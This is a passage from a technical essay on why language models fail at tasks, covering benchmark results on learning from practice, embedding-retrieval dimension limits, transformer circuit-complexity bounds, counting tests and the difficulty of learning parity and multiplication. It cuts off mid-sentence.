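| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
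| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

GPT-5.5 gained about as much from this setting as the models had gained from the first strategy guide. Claude Fable 5 lost almost as much, so no single setting works best for every model. Epoch AI now compacts at 250,000 tokens for all models except the Fable series.

GPT-6 Astra caused a much larger jump. According to Epoch AI's summary of its *EBR-bench update* of 7 October 2026, Astra scored perfectly on over half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which lets a player bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue management. The best human participant had used the card too, and earlier models had played it without realising its full potential. Epoch AI considers the tactic legitimate, but banned the card in September because it wanted to test more than whether a model can find one trick. In checks on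 several other leading models, removing the card did not significantly change their scores.

The perfect scores don't show whether Astra learned the tactic through practice. It may have worked out the card's power from the rules before its first game, or discovered it in the sixth game and written it down. Two-game runs with the card allowed would help distinguish these possibilities. The tactic is also unusually easy to carry over, because a sentence or two in the notes may be enough, whereas managing fatigue takes good judgement in every round.

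### Why scores rise in EdgeBench

Six days after Epoch AI published its first results, *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reported nearly the opposite. It gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. On a scale from 0 to 100, Opus 4.8's average score rose from 39.0 after 2 hours to 51.3 after 12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 36.8 to 48.4. Both models had shown no improvement at Earthborne Rangers, so the difference in results must come from the tasks, the harness or the way of measuring.

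The average scores closely follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

*S*(*t*) is the best score reached by time *t*, *S*_max is the level at which the curve flattens, *t*_mid is the time needed to reach half that level, and β sets how steep the rise is. If *S*_max is 60, *t*_mid is one hour and β is 1, a model scores 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 55 after twelve. For all five models, the curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over time. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point.

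ByteDance Seed derives the formula from a simple model of progress. Let *x* be the share of the attainable points that the model has already earned. Earned points help it to earn others, as when a working program makes it possible to test a new feature, but fewer points remain as *x* grows. If progress depends on both, and each doubling of the time opens up about the same amount of new difficulty, then

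$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

The solution is the S-shaped curve above. Its close fit is weak evidence for this mechanism, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. *S*_max does not prove that there is a structural limit either. ByteDance Seed describes it as the level attainable in the fitted range, not necessarily an upper bound on performance.

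The curves are smooth because they average many tasks. Scores on single tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks, and the fit gets steadily better as more tasks are averaged. A game on which a model makes no progress for hours would barely affect the average with 133 other tasks. EBR-bench consists of one game, so its flat curve could be one of the plateaus that an average hides. The average can still rise only if scores rise on at least some tasks.

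Part of the rise comes from reporting the best score so far. Suppose a model learns nothing and its score on each attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Its average score stays at 50, but the best of six attempts averages about 86. EBR-bench would show a flat line for this model, while EdgeBench would show a rising one. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, using the same 12 hours either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run reached 43.0 points, and the best of the six attempts reached 36.1. The 6.9-point difference comes from being able to build on earlier work.

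The model may be building on its earlier work, though, rather than on lessons from it. In a continuous run, the model keeps its files, including any half-finished program or proof. Someone can improve an essay by revising it for 12 hours without becoming a better writer. In Earthborne Rangers, each playthrough starts afresh, so only knowledge can carry over. A closer comparison would be to give a model its notes from one EdgeBench task, but none of its finished work, and set it a similar task. The eight games in EdgeBench come closest to this, because the model plays many episodes and each run is different. Their average curve also rises in an S shape, although it is noisier because there are so few tasks.

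Feedback probably also matters a great deal. EdgeBench models can test their work as often as they like and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns scores or diagnostics. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave signal. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. But the judge scored each part of the analysis separately, which showed that the reconstruction of the two black holes' motion was the weakest part. GPT-5.5 concentrated on that part and raised the part's score from 64.2 to 89.0 within an hour. GPT-5.5's best overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run. In Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, models play far fewer times and have to discover which events count as objectives.

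Even when good feedback is available, a model has to seek it out. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games its program had played against the seven strongest opponents. This is a correlation, and a better model may finish a working program sooner and have more time left for practice.

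EdgeBench's tasks also favour learning, because ByteDance Seed looked for ones that no current model can master and that allow continuous improvement. Epoch AI also wanted a game in which nothing obvious would prevent progress, but didn't select it for frequent or detailed feedback. Feedback, task choice and the ability of EdgeBench models to keep their work seem the most likely reasons for most of the difference. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time. A simple experiment would give the models playing Earthborne Rangers a report after each game that lists the objectives they missed and the causes of their fatigue.

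EdgeBench also measured how much each model improved in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because models made similarly weak first attempts, averaging about 7 points. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. EdgeBench fitted a trend to the leading models and found that "learning speed" doubled about every three months. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so the trend isn't due only to more attempts.

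A larger gain doesn't necessarily mean better learning, however. A model that writes better code can improve more in two hours even if it uses feedback no better than its predecessor. Comparing models with similar first scores only partly controls for this, because a weak first attempt may reflect an unfamiliar format that the stronger model quickly adjusts to. In July, Epoch AI found no evidence that learning through repeated play had improved over the previous year. The gains it measured in October fit better with a rising trend, but there are too few of them to estimate a doubling time.

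### How much experience does a new game take?

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures whether a model succeeds and how much experience it needs. The model plays a series of small, turn-based games without instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, infer the goal and reach it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that needs far more actions may eventually complete the level by trial and error, but it has learned less from each action.

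In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tended to act about as efficiently as people once they had understood a game's mechanics, although the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient. The result shows that Astra needed little interaction with each game, but it may still have reasoned at length between actions, which the action count doesn't measure.

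Astra achieved this efficiency in one of two harnesses, and its overall scores differed greatly between them. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons before acting.

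| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who used only the Standard harness at low effort would conclude that Astra fails most of the test. With the other harness, the same model scores 98.0% with the same weights. Most of the apparent limit therefore came from losing information between requests, and Astra had no lasting difficulty in learning the games. At maximum effort, the other harness also reduced the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000, presumably in part because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

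ARC Prize reports the Standard harness score because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because the foundation believes a future AI with general human-level ability should succeed under those conditions. It also reports the Provider Adapter harness score, which measures what Astra can do with the tools its developer designed for it. Which score describes the model depends on whether the harness counts as part of the model.

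Astra's success here is consistent with the weaker gains at Earthborne Rangers. The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules without chance, so one well-chosen action can show what a button does. In a game with a shuffled deck, a bad result may come from a poor strategy or an unlucky draw, and a player may need several games to tell which.

More elaborate software doesn't always help. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures how much systems gain from earlier tasks across six task sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average gain, 0.241, whether it relied on in-context learning alone or ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. In-context learning alone also cost less.

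### When the lesson is already in the prompt

A model that fails to learn from practice may be unable to find the right lesson or unable to use it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility with CL-bench, which supplies all the necessary information at the start. Experts wrote 500 documents containing new or little-known material, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the documents, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so what it already knew could not have helped much.

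When given the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, only slightly above the 21.2% it scored with less time to reason. Scores were lowest, at about 12%, when models had to infer a pattern from data or work within a simulated environment. Those tasks are closer to what practice requires than applying a written rule is. The models tested are several generations older than Astra, so the figures don't show how well current models do.

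The marking is also strict. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer that misses any of them fails. A model that met each criterion with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. The criteria in a real task are related, so this is a rough guide, but a score of 23.7% is compatible with a model that gets most of the details right.

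In one such failure, the document described the software for a fleet of delivery drones, and the task was to plan an urgent delivery of hazardous material. The user demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly noticed that the documentation contained no such command and refused to use one. But its alternative plan left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify which drone to send or where. Its response met two of the four criteria.

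Between 55 and 66% of the failed answers ignored something in the document, and between 60 and 66% misapplied something (many did both). The models with higher scores generally ignored less, but they misapplied information almost as often as the others, which better notes alone wouldn't fix. Dou and colleagues propose training models on documents with unfamiliar content and tasks that depend on them, so that the models learn to rely on the prompt. If that works, learning from the prompt is itself a skill that models lack but can acquire through fine-tuning.

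## Which failures follow from the design of the model?

Failed fine-tuning shows only that the training tried so far doesn't work. A mathematical proof can show that no training will work unless the design changes. Such a proof needs a fixed architecture, a task that can grow, and a bound that holds for every setting of the weights, and so for any setting that training could find. The task has to grow because almost any design can handle small enough cases, so the proof has to show that some size is too large.

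### Why a search engine can't return every set of documents

The clearest example comes from search. An *embedding model* is a language model that turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. A search engine that uses one computes the vectors of all its documents in advance. When a query arrives, the engine computes the query's vector, scores each document by the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries), and returns the *k* documents with the highest scores. Most models scale every vector to length 1, so the top document is the one whose vector is closest in direction to the query's.

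Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that a vector's dimension, the number of entries in it, limits which sets of documents a query can return. For example, with two dimensions, every vector of length 1 is a point on a circle. If four documents lie on the circle in the order A, B, C, D, and a query returns the two documents closest to its own point on the circle, those two are always neighbours. The possible results are therefore AB, BC, CD and DA. No query can return A and C, because it would have to skip over B or D.

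Training could move the documents so that A and C become neighbours, but another pair would then be unavailable, because two of the six pairs are always missing. With 46 documents on the circle, queries can return only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

With a third dimension, the documents lie on a sphere, and four of them at the corners of a triangular pyramid allow all six pairs. A query can return two documents, and no others, exactly when an edge joins them in the solid whose corners are the documents. But *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) notes that no solid with five or more corners has an edge between every pair. A solid with 46 corners has at most 132 edges, so there are at least 903 pairs, out of 1,035, that no query can return.

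Surprisingly, the obstacle disappears in four dimensions, where some arrangements of any number of points have an edge between every pair. The catch is that the scores of the right and wrong documents become almost equal, so a small rounding error can change the result. Weller and colleagues therefore require the lowest score of a correct document to exceed the highest score of a wrong one by at least 2γ. To return every set of *k* documents out of *n* with this gap, the dimension *d* must satisfy

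$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof compares volumes. If two queries have to return different sets of documents, their vectors must be at least 2γ apart, or their scores would be too similar for both gaps to hold. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The larger ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)*ᵈ* of the smaller ones. Each set of documents needs its own small ball, so there can be no more sets than that.

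Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which they consider roughly standard in practice. Embeddings of a million documents then need at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. With a billion documents, sets of 1,000 need at least 6,177 dimensions, more than the roughly 4,096 in the largest embeddings used in research. These figures assume that users may want any possible set, though real users ask for only a tiny fraction of them.

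The bound also depends heavily on the gap. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents if the gap can be arbitrarily small. But for pairs among 46 documents, their construction guarantees a gap of only about one hundred-millionth. Getting the widest possible gap takes about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions, which grows slowly with the number of documents, *n*. That helps explain why vectors with about 1,000 entries work for collections of billions of documents.

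### Taking the language model out of the test

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to see whether the limit matters in practice. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has exactly two correct documents. These all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every pair in that group.

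Leading embedding models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results, though the task looks trivial. In a version with only the 46 documents, the best model's top two results included less than 60% of the correct ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and the 46 documents in one prompt, so the questions themselves weren't the problem.

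Weller and colleagues then tried to separate the possible causes. They fine-tuned an embedding model on similar queries about things that the test didn't mention. The share of correct documents in its top ten rose only from near zero to at most 2.8%, though this training should have helped more if the model had merely been unfamiliar with the task. When they trained the model on the test queries themselves, it learned most of the answers, although a version with 64 dimensions still made mistakes.

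Before building LIMIT, Weller and colleagues tested the geometry without a language model. They started with random vectors for the documents and queries and adjusted them directly until every query returned the right pair of documents. The test didn't involve reading text or generalising to new queries, so only the geometry and the optimisation method could cause a failure. For 46 documents, 12 dimensions were enough. The embedding models had at least 85 times as many, so a lack of dimensions can't explain why they failed.

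Weller and colleagues used the same method to estimate how many documents an embedding of a given dimension can handle. For several small dimensions, they added documents until the free vectors could no longer return every pair, then extended the resulting curve to larger dimensions. The curve predicts failure at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Bangachev and colleagues found that free vectors succeed in far fewer dimensions with a different training objective, so at least part of the failure came from the optimisation. The estimates are therefore not the upper limit for all embedding models that Weller and colleagues take them to be.

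In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) investigated what keeps models from finding the correct documents on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, searches with these query vectors found over 95% of the correct documents, even when the document vectors came from DistilBERT, a small older model. When a trained model produced the query vectors instead, searches rarely found more than 50%.

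After fine-tuning on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered every training query correctly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for held-out queries. It had seen all 46 relevant documents in training, so it had memorised the answers without learning a rule that worked on new queries. GTE-ModernColBERT, which stores a separate vector for each token and matches the query's words to the document's, found 99.8% after fine-tuning.

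This comparison suggests that the problem is having only one vector per document, whatever its dimension. That vector has to summarise the whole document before the query is known. But the two models also differ in other ways, and Wikum and colleagues accept that their results partly reflect how they fine-tuned. Suitable query vectors exist, so a better training method might still find a rule that produces them.

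Theory and experiment agree better on a harder task. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs queries and documents for which single vectors must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while a moderate number of vectors per document is enough. On ANDOR, the paper's benchmark for this limit, fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector models.

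### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A similar proof exists for the transformers that generate text. Imagine five cups in a row, A to E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, and "move the last cup to the front" then gives EBACD. In the opposite order, the same instructions give AEBCD. Because the order matters, the model can't find the final arrangement by counting how often each instruction occurs.

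A person would keep track of the current arrangement and update it after every instruction, so 1,000 instructions would take 1,000 updates. A transformer with 50 layers has only 50 rounds of computation before it produces its next token. It works on all the tokens in parallel in each round, so a longer input increases the work in each round but not the number of rounds.

Computer scientists study this with circuits made of simple gates. A *threshold gate* switches on when at least a certain number of its inputs are on. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve when their depth, the number of gates in a row, stays the same for every input length. The total number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof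 that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its weights.

Rearranging five cups is probably outside TC⁰. Merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, is faster than following them one at a time. A thousand instructions become 500, then 250, and after about ten rounds only one is left. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers doesn't. For up to four cups, a cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds, but nobody knows of such a method for five.

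The conclusion depends on the unproven conjecture that no such method exists. If one does exist, TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most experts believe the two classes differ.

The proof also assumes limited numerical precision. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to store a position in the text. With unlimited precision, a model might store a list of instructions in one number, and the proof would no longer apply. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists different bounds for different assumptions about precision. Real models use a fixed number of digits, so the proof's limit applies to them too. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

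Finally, the proof concerns one fixed transformer that must be right for lists of every length. It does not give a length at which a real model has to fail.

### How written steps lift the bound

If the model can write a *chain of thought*, which is text it produces before its answer, it can record the arrangement after each instruction. To write the next arrangement, it only has to look up the last one and apply one more instruction, which takes a fixed number of layers. Each new token passes through all the layers again, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the chain of thought.

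Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing different numbers of steps. In the table, *n* is the length of the input. The limits again rest on standard conjectures.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | The final state of any machine with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
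| About *n*² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n* |

For 1,000 instructions, log *n* is about ten steps. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which so few steps help. About 1,000 steps are enough for the cups, which have only 120 possible arrangements. The last row covers a very wide range of problems, but running a large model for that many steps would often be too expensive.

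*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion even when the precision stays fixed as the input grows. Without written steps, the model's depth limits how many computations it can do one after another. Writing *T* steps raises that limit to *T*. For example, a problem about rearrangements of five elements needs only a linear number of steps.

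Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, though training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume slight changes to the standard transformer for their positive results, such as a more flexible way of rescaling numbers between layers. The limits hold with or without these changes.

An evaluator who demands an immediate answer can therefore create a structural limit that wouldn't exist if the model could write out its steps. If a model fails the cups task when it has to answer at once but succeeds when it can write 1,000 steps first, the test conditions caused the failure, and fine-tuning the model to answer at once may be the wrong remedy.

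### Letters behind the tokens

People often blame the tokeniser when a model miscounts the letters in a word. A tokeniser might split "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry" and give the model only a number for each piece. Those numbers don't show how many r's the word contains.

This resembles the invented Tarn example, but the Tarn tokeniser turned two spaces and three spaces into the same token, which destroyed information that no weights could have recovered. The token for "berry" always stands for the same five letters, so a model can learn its spelling as it would learn any other fact. Training text contains dictionaries, rhymes, typing errors and words spelt out letter by letter, and models can usually spell common words on request.

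A large model also has enough room to store the spellings of its tokens. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens with an average of six letters, the spellings contain at most about 2.8 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per weight, so the spellings would take up about 1.4 million weights, a tiny part of a large model.

A failure to count letters is therefore more likely to be an acquisition limit, if the model never learned a rare token's spelling, or an elicitation failure, if it knows the spelling but doesn't use it. An evaluator can check by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, it could already count but had trouble accessing the letters. If it still fails, the tokeniser probably wasn't the main cause.

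### How far can models count?

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) introduces a counting test that avoids most tokenisation problems. The input is a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and the model has to count them. The commas stop the tokeniser from merging a run of letters into one token, and Dai and Fan checked the token counts for each tokeniser they evaluated.

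The test starts with 16 rows of about 32 items, each up to 20% longer or shorter than that. The model passes if

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\frac{|\hat{x}_i-x_i|}{L} < 0.05$$

where *L* is the central length, *x*ᵢ is the true number of items in a row and *x̂*ᵢ is the model's answer. The average error must be below 5% of *L*, so a passing model needn't be exactly right every time. After a pass, the rows get longer. After a failure, the test searches between the longest length passed and the shortest failed to find the model's *counting capacity*. A model that only guesses near the middle of the range has about a 0.025% chance of passing a round.

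Dai and Fan tested 126 model versions without tools. The highest capacity listed in their *Supplementary Information* was 2,176, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5.4 reached 608, Gemini 3.1 Pro 352 and GPT-5 112. About a quarter of the versions failed at the starting length. These capacities are far below the models' context windows, which often hold hundreds of thousands of tokens.

As the rows grew, the models counted correctly up to a point and then abruptly switched to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true number was far away. Changing the letter or the separator moved this point for several models, sometimes without much change in the number of tokens.

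Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an openly released Google model that made its first mistake at 27 items. A simple measurement of this activity rose in step with the count until about the point where the answers went wrong. They conclude that models pass through a limited supply of internal states, like a child counting on its fingers, and start guessing when the states run out. They think reliable counting needs changes to the architecture, such as an external memory, and that larger models, more training and longer answers won't be enough.

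That goes further than the evidence. For example, the circuit bound doesn't rule out counting. A threshold gate that needs 500 active inputs can distinguish 499 from 500, so constant-depth circuits built from these gates can count inputs of any length.

Limited numerical precision is a more plausible cause within the design. If a model spreads its attention evenly over *n* items, one marked item gets 1/*n* of it, and later layers could work out *n* from that share. But a common 16-bit number format keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so it rounds 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 to the same value. A model can combine many such numbers, so this rounding doesn't set a definite limit on how many items it can count. Dai and Fan list precision as one of several possible causes, with the way models encode positions and the lack of a memory that they update step by step. They leave open which matters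 most.

Lack of practice could also explain the results. People rarely need to count 700 identical letters, so models may have learned to count only rows of ordinary length. Differences within one model family fit this explanation. Capacity fell from 2,176 for Claude Opus 4 to 1,536 for Opus 4.5 and 768 for Opus 4.6, although the later models are generally stronger. It's hard to see why an unavoidable limit of transformers would become stricter in later models. Changes in training seem at least as likely a cause, though Anthropic may also have changed the architecture. Dai and Fan did no fine-tuning, which would be the obvious way to test for an acquisition limit.

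The instructions also require a single number "with no words, punctuation, or explanation", which discourages the model from writing down a running count. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a simple counting machine by writing about *n* steps. There is therefore no known structural reason for a model to fail if it is allowed to number the items one by one.

Dai and Fan reply that reasoning models, which can write hidden text before they answer, did little better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a capacity of 352 with its reasoning mode on or off. But a model that reasons at length isn't necessarily counting item by item. In one published example, most of DeepSeek R1's very long reasoning text is about whether to count commas or letters. The model then numbers the items from 1 to 96 and gets the right answer. This is weak evidence that the numbering worked, because the text had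 already given 96 as a possible answer several times before the list began. Some models, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, also counted step by step when instructed not to, but their capacities were still well below that of Opus 4.

A better experiment would have each model number every item, then compare the resulting count with the model's direct answer. If numbering removes the failure, the limit applies to answering directly. If models lose their place while numbering, the next step would be to fine-tune them on long lists and test them on even longer ones.

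### From a theorem to a test of ordinary size

Most benchmarks are too small for these theorems to explain a failure. A list of 1,000 cup instructions takes about ten rounds of merging. If each round needs two layers, 20 layers are enough, and many language models have more. Even a million instructions would need about 40 layers. A failure after 30 instructions is far below this limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which GPT-4 did worse on problems that required longer chains of dependent steps. The model's limited depth would explain this, but so would a small chance of error at each step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. More training could reduce that error rate without changing the architecture.

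The bound for search is easier to compare with a real test because it gives a number. At γ = 0.1, returning every pair of LIMIT's 46 relevant documents requires at least three dimensions. The models tested had over 1,000 dimensions, so the bound doesn't explain their failure. The experiments with free vectors confirmed this.

For the cups, an evaluator can test whether depth causes the failures by comparing models with different numbers of layers. If each round of merging takes two layers, every two extra layers should double the length of list that a well-trained model can handle, so ten extra layers should multiply it by 32. Results that followed this pattern would be good evidence that depth was the cause. If models with 20 and 80 layers both began to fail at 30 instructions, the evaluator would have to look for another cause, starting with how the models were trained.

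## Why can a model fail to learn what it could in principle compute?

Models are trained by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly measures the loss on some examples, calculates which small change to the weights would lower it, and makes that change. If no small change helps much, training can stall even though far better weights exist, a problem called an optimisation failure. To prove that this has happened, researchers must show that good weights exist, by writing them out by hand or finding them with a different training method.

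### Weights that compute parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one bit reverses the answer. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves two limits on how well transformers can do this task.

Transformers with *hard attention*, where each attention head uses only the position with the highest score, cannot compute parity at every length. Hahn showed that fixing a small fraction of the input bits in the right way makes the output depend on only a few of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity without changing the output, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong.

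Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn proved that changing one symbol in a string of length *n* changes such a model's final result by at most a constant divided by *n*, so its outputs for odd and even strings become almost identical as strings get longer. This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, since a probability of 50.001% is enough to pick the right answer. Hahn also pointed out that a transformer can handle all strings up to any chosen length, so the results may not matter for practical systems.

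Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then wrote out the weights of a two-layer transformer that gets parity right at every length. On the string 10110, which has three ones, it works as follows:

1. The first layer attends equally to all positions, which gives the share of ones.
2. Each position compares its own number with the count of ones. The two match at position 3, which gets a mark.
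3. In the second layer, one attention head (a separate unit of the attention mechanism) favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between them shows that the mark is at an odd position.

In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, this transformer made no mistakes, but its confidence shrank as Hahn had predicted. When *n*, which here includes a start marker, is even, the final score is

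$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where *k* is the number of ones and *c* is a positive constant. A positive score means odd. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak could make it as confident as they liked by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position, but only by leaving out a small constant that real implementations include.

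They also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encoding, but these failed to learn parity under all the settings they tried. The fact that a transformer can recognise a pattern therefore doesn't mean that it can do so confidently or learn to do so.

Their construction encodes each position as a fraction of the total length, which a model that reads from left to right doesn't know in advance. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes this requirement with a four-layer transformer that uses ordinary soft attention. It also proves that one layer is never enough to compute parity at every length, so parity is a structural limit for one-layer transformers. If a four-layer transformer fails to learn parity, the cause may instead be optimisation.

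### Why training misses them

One weight in Chiang and Cholak's transformer scales the count of ones, and its correct value is 1. If it were 1.002, a count of 5 would become 5.01, which is still closest to position 5. But a count of 500 would become 501, so the mark would move to an odd position and the answer would be wrong. Longer strings therefore require a more exact weight. Chiang and Cholak found that the loss goes up and down so rapidly around the correct value that gradient descent would struggle to find it even if it started nearby.

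Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this problem doesn't depend on how the solution is built. They start from a task's *average sensitivity*, the average number of positions at which changing one bit changes the answer. For strings of length *n*, it is *n* for parity, roughly √*n* for deciding whether most bits are ones, and 1 for reporting the first bit. They then measure how sharply the output changes when the weights move slightly:

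$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\Big[\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_{\theta}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

A transformer's *sharpness* is the average squared change in its output when its weights are changed randomly by an amount of size ρ. For a wide transformer that computes parity, with correct outputs of +1 and −1, sharpness approaches at least about 1 as the strings get longer, however small ρ is. A model that always answered 0, halfway between the two correct outputs, would have a squared error of 1. Almost any tiny change to the weights therefore ruins the solution if the strings are long enough.

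Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of one length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits. Some runs learned parity, and the sharpness of their solutions rose steadily with the length. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower for the less sensitive tasks. On strings of 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly during training, and sharpness jumped at the same moment.

The theorem leaves some of the difficulty unexplained. It concerns very long strings and transformers that attend to the whole input at once, while most language models attend only to earlier tokens. It also describes the loss around a solution without proving that training can't reach that solution. The safest conclusion is that a model may learn parity on short strings and still fail on longer ones, because a small error in the weights matters more as the strings grow.

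Later experiments fit this conclusion. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tested a transformer on longer strings than those in training. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the task was to compare counts, but was between 82 and 86% when the task was to recognise strings with an even number of *a*'s, up to a maximum of 16 to 64. Even the lower scores may overstate what the model learned. If half the test strings were valid, a model that checked only the maximum would score 75%, because half of the invalid strings exceed it.

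The architecture contributes to the failure, since recurrent networks such as the LSTM learn parity easily. A developer can still help a transformer by training it to write down the parity after each bit. Each step then depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays low. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness also stayed low with this method, even for strings of around 300 bits.

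### Four-digit multiplication

Multiplication shows more clearly what goes wrong inside a model. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The models started from random weights and trained on 80,800 examples, with all numbers written last digit first. The table shows the share of 1,000 held-out products that each model got entirely right.

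| Training method | Layers | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 2 | about 1% |
| Questions and answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Answers plus an added training objective | 2 | 99% |

The two-layer model with ordinary training also got only about 1% of its training examples right, so it had not memorised them. It got 81% of individual digits right, and that figure was no higher after 60 passes through the data. The model first learned the two rightmost digits of the product and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between.

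These are the digits that require the most information. If *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, *a*₁ and *b*₁ the ones before them, and so on, then digit *c*ₖ of the product comes from

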